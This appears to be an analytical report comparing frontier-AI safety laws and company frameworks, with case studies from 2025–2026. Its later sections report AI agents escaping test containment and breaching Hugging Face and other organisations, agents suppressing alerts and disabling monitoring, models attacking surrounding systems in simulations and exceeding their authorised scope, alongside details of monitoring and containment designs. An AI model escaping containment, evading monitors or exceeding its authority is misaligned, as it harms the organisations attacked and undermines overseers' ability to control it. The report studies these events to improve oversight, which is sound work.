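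The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed the White House accord, which it said covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those are parts of a management system. One of the six is Meta, which refused to sign the EU code. Signing the accord is a smaller commitment, since nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is separate from the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. That order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

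| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer define thresholds? | Yes, at levels it chooses | Yes, as in California | Yes, as in California | No | Not among the main reported terms |
| Must work stop? | Only if the developer's framework promises it | No general duty reported | No general duty reported | No | No duty reported |
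| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The developer | The developer, subject to any state rules | The developer | The developer | Each company, as far as reported |
| Who checks? | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | A yearly independent auditor; the attorney general | An auditor, if the developer hires one | An external auditor and a board committee |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil fines, lower than first proposed | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Auditors can lose their designation or registration | None in law |

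### What an auditor can verify

Anyone can read the invented developer's website to check that it has a threshold. Checking that staff followed it requires test records, the adjusted score of 70 and proof that the safeguards were working before release. To judge whether 70 is adequate, an auditor would have to compare the developer's tolerance with its estimates of how likely an outbreak is at each score. By those estimates, 70 is too high, because a model without safeguards would reach the tolerance at a score of about 64.

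Under SB 53, outsiders can easily make the first check but will find the second difficult. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, but it may redact trade secrets and security details. The attorney general may therefore have to rely on employees to learn of a breach, and the law protects those who work on these risks if they report one. It also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

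Illinois assigns the second check to a paid auditor instead of volunteers. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting risk processes to showing that they operate. The audit still comes late. The hypothetical developer finishes a model every six months, so an auditor might not discover that one was released without its safeguards until the next was already on sale.

An Illinois auditor's scope to judge whether a framework is adequate depends on what counts as a "material gap". A missing test clearly qualifies. A threshold set too high might also qualify, but a developer could argue that the auditor should only compare its conduct with its framework. On that narrower reading, the audit would give much the same assurance as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with the advantage that the company must publish the framework that the auditor works from.

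SB 813 is the American text that comes closest to a check on adequacy. To be designated as an auditor, an organisation must propose its benchmarks and methods, and the state considers how well the organisation assesses risk. Developers have a reason to buy an audit, because a court hearing a claim for harm may treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. But the state sets no acceptable level of risk, so two designated auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year.

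### One policy for several laws

Companies that operate in all these places could write one policy to the strictest standard or keep separate documents. OpenAI keeps separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework for California and the public summary of its framework for the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains in force. The newer document doesn't mention New York or Illinois.

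OpenAI combined the EU's and California's legal requirements. It uses "systemic risk" for both the European and the Californian concept and treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as one document. It names a different company as responsible in each place, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees risk for EU purposes. It promises a changelog within 30 days of a material update, which matches California's deadline, and an assessment at least every 12 months, as the EU code requires.

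The definition of harm fits less well. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas the newer document starts at more than 50 deaths, as California's law does. Yet the newer document's second biology tier has almost the same wording as the older High threshold, which is help that lets a novice make a known biological threat. That may be reasonable, since such help could lead to a small attack or a large one. But OpenAI doesn't explain why a capability level chosen for thousands of deaths also suits 50.

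The public text also lacks the measurable tiers for harmful manipulation that the EU code requires, though the full version for the AI Office may contain them. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on how many accounts a campaign runs and whom it reaches.

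Dividing the policy between two documents also affects what officials can enforce. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical threshold. In the newer document, it promises not to release a model whose residual risk is too high and makes approval for further development depend on acceptable risk, but it makes no equally explicit promise to halt. Since OpenAI designated the newer document as its framework under SB 53, a lawyer could argue that California can't fine the company for breaking the promise in the older one. The attorney general might reply that OpenAI describes its practices through both documents and refers readers to the older one for details of governance.

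That gives companies a reason to put their most ambitious commitments outside the document the law covers. A single policy avoids the problem, but a sentence written to satisfy EU rules can lead to a fine under California law. The hypothetical developer could reduce these problems by putting every binding promise in one core document, with a short annex for each jurisdiction on recipients, deadlines and the responsible company.

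Incident deadlines are the easiest part to combine. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days. A rule of 48 hours, shortened to 24 when someone may die or suffer serious injury, would meet all these deadlines if the clock starts when staff first suspect a model's involvement. Staff must then decide which authorities to tell. For example, California counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt, while the EU code requires a report of serious security breaches even if nobody is harmed.

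OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. That wording could be enough in California, where SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, but it won't be enough in Illinois from 2028. If the invented developer hires an auditor in 2027, it will have time to find and fix its worst gaps before anyone publishes a summary of them.

### Federal attempts to override state law

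SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. No federal statute had done so by early December 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

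Federal pressure can still stop a state bill without a federal statute. A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

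The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, came closer to overriding the states by statute. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up nearly everything in the three state laws. The wording left unclear whether laws already in force would count as new. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let states keep laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors had not released the full revised text, and they will have to reintroduce the bill in January unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

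Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) expect that states may still move faster than Congress. Industry wants one national standard because companies sell the same product in every state. At a December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, opposed broad preemption but agreed that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal rule therefore has the best chance of wide support if it covers frontier safety.

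State law already leaves room for a federal minimum. California may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois may also accept them on catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal minimum would be harder to apply where the state and federal systems differ in kind. If a federal auditor judged every three years whether thresholds were adequate, and an Illinois auditor checked every year whether staff had followed them, officials would have no obvious way to decide which law protected people better. The invented developer would be wise to prepare for both audits.

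## How the two structures held up in real cases

From May 2025, developers had to apply their policies to models that might be dangerous. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each acted because a model had passed an alert line or a capability threshold, or because nobody could rule out that it had. Anthropic also withdrew its best-known promise. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI shelved a model because of how it behaved. The main questions for each case are what the company had promised, what happened, and whether a threshold or a management system would have caught the problem. The cases are few, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

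### Anthropic's third safety level, May 2025

Anthropic's policy in early 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Because of the second condition, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them.

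Until then, Anthropic had released every model under ASL-2. It trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

The second condition matters for the invented developer's new model. A rule that applies only at 70, with no 10-point allowance, would let through a model that scored 60. A rule like Anthropic's would not, because sampling error alone would prevent anyone from claiming that the model was far below 70.

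Anthropic could follow its threshold rule because it had started preparing early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic concluded its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, but began building them anyway because it expected that a later model might. A management system requires this kind of ordinary planning. Without it, the threshold rule would have left Anthropic with a finished model and no adequate way to protect it.

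*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says TIME reported that testers had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. But no one can tell whether the protections prevented anything, because when no attack happens, there is no record of whether anyone was planning one or which safeguard stopped it.

### Google's cyber alert

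Google DeepMind's framework already had alert thresholds when the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025), the company responds to an alert with a plan, which for misuse mostly consists of protecting the weights against theft and making the released model harder to abuse.

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning threshold for the first critical level of help to cyber-attackers but did not reach the level itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In its later report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that its work on this risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also passed the early-warning threshold without reaching the critical level, according to Google's text as reproduced in ConductAtlas'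 *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

An alert line is supposed to give this kind of warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro and was still below the critical level, so Google had at least that long to prepare. On a less favourable reading, an alert that every new model sets off no longer prompts new action. Outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, because Google DeepMind doesn't publish a pass mark for the critical level in its framework.

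Google handled publication less well. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had not yet published a key safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google's practice was to publish one detailed technical report per family of models, and it planned the next for after the 2.5 series became generally available. People were therefore using the preview before outsiders could read the full test results.

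A capability threshold does not address late reporting. An internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001 might not have caught Google's late report either, because Google's rule tied the report to general availability, and on that reading Google was following its rule.

### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, where its framework calls for a halt. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

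OpenAI based this finding on several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

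OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm: at the direction of a malicious user, or through unauthorised actions of its own. To limit misuse, OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders later. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse. To limit unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that can stop the model while it works. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it.

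OpenAI's threshold, a rule from 2025, led to delays and restricted access in 2026, when the company had a valuable model to sell. A management system without the threshold might have produced the same decision, but OpenAI would have had more freedom to describe the tests as one consideration among many.

The threshold had much less influence on how long the delay lasted. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and by 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for release. OpenAI made that judgement itself and announced it. In its 2023 framework, the company had said that it would not release any model above "medium risk", but it dropped that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The old rule might not have prevented Astra's release, because OpenAI would still have decided how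 risky the model was with its safeguards in place.

OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework while it was assessing Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, which mostly dated from 2023. The changes announced in August added safeguards, but nothing in the framework would have prevented OpenAI from weakening its safeguards instead.

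### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and covers the company's commitments about competitors in an appendix.

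Holden Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought readers had too easily got the impression that the company had bound itself.

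*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, cautiously supports part of this defence. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, but that the effect depends on how Anthropic implements the new policy and how other companies react.

The honesty argument is a good reason to announce a change openly, but it doesn't show that the change was right. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company most wants to carry on. Anthropic exempted this situation. If every developer adopted the same exemption, nobody would have to stop in a close race. The newsletter Transformer headlined its February report "The end of voluntary pauses". But a single company that stops while its rivals continue may do little to reduce the total risk, and it loses its influence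 over how the others behave. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that influence is worth more than the pause, and neither has much evidence.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with measures that look more like a management system. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and issues Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This answers the objection that a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to its title page.

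In its first results, reported in April, Anthropic said it had met two goals from the roadmap. It had launched some ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. An auditor could easily confirm both, but they are activities, and a company could complete many of them while the danger from its models increased. The old pledge was crude, but it did connect a level of danger to a consequence.

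Anthropic has since delayed work without a pledge requiring it to. According to TechCrunch's reporting, as summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. A company can therefore choose to show restraint, but outsiders could not have predicted or demanded this delay.

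### Agents that got out of their tests

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI foresaw part of what went wrong in July 2026. Alongside the High threshold for cyber ability, it warned that models able to get past isolated test environments or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. It also listed a model's ability and tendency to undermine safeguards as a research topic. However, its requirement for safeguards against a misbehaving model covered large-scale use inside the company and did not clearly extend to tests.

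The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of OpenAI's models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full cyber ability, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The main failure was in containment. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the incident and concluded that the ones it used for released models at the time would have prevented it.

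Threshold policies helped create this danger because they depend on tests of a model's full ability, usually without its refusals. If a policy's safeguards apply only after the test, the model is least protected while testers are trying to draw out its most dangerous behavior. A drafter can fix this by requiring strict containment for any test of a dangerous ability, whatever the result.

Oversight failed as well. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A management system is meant to produce such judgements but can't guarantee that they are right. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have checked whether OpenAI monitored what it had planned to monitor, and might well have been satisfied. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored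 or missed signs of the escape before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If that is true, a working procedure for following up such signs would have had a better chance than an audit of catching the failure.

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The next month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt suggests that Anthropic saw a weakness in its work with suppliers as well as in its own containment. OpenAI also recognised that risk in August, when it promised to recommend security controls to the outside partners that run its riskier tests.

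Capability thresholds don't cover suppliers' conduct, whereas Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 does. But Anthropic was already certified to that standard when the breaches happened. This is weak evidence against certification, because the certificate may not have covered the test environments. None of the cases supports certification either, because none involves a certified management system preventing a severe harm.

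An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab, which would include Google and Meta, had identified the same challenge. The statement comes from a company defending itself in court, and labs with the same problem may have handled it very differently.

### Changes at OpenAI after July

OpenAI first isolated its research systems more strictly, so that a single breach would no longer give a model unauthorised access to the internet. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it was using its strongest models to look for ways out.

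OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

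OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded July activity through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the replay.

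An incident on 20 September was a fairer test because it was new. A model in training got past the network controls and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so oversight worked even though containment had failed again. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It also built a control that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. An incident, not a capability threshold, triggered the 11-day halt, which supports the case for a process that can stop work for reasons nobody listed in advance.

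Monitoring also has limits. According to the lawsuit described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

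### A model held back for its behaviour

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. In a simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small risk. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and a widely used model performs far more than 100 tasks.

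The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back while working to meet its safety standards.

A capability threshold could not have identified this problem. OpenAI had already released Astra at the Critical level, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have had the same dangerous abilities and still been acceptable if it had behaved as well as Astra. But it was more likely to exceed its instructions. A policy can address this with a behavioural limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a stated test, or with a wider safety review before each release. A limit gives outsiders something to check, while a review can also catch bad behaviour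 that the limit doesn't mention. OpenAI has moved towards wider reviews, and without published test results nobody outside the company can judge how close the decision was.

### Outside checks after the incidents

Who does this work also matters. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI says the team still exists. Readers cannot settle the matter from a threshold policy, but an auditor with access to staff records could probably do so in a day.

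California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The reported claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are both much older than SB 53. OpenAI's warning about models that escape test environments may help the state argue that the company foresaw the danger, which could give other companies' lawyers a reason to keep such warnings out of their policies.

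The same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them "deep access" to models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and linked the arrangement to its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

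Under unusually specific terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored went this far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

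### A proposed threshold for oversight

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a new use for thresholds. According to InfoCom's summary, all developers would share limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed one of these limits, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

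Unlike the if-then commitments in companies' frameworks, this one would use general ability as its trigger instead of a named danger such as help with weapons, and its response would address the kind of oversight failure that occurred in July. Because the limits would apply to every developer, they would also weaken the excuse that rivals are less careful.

Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. The company also did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
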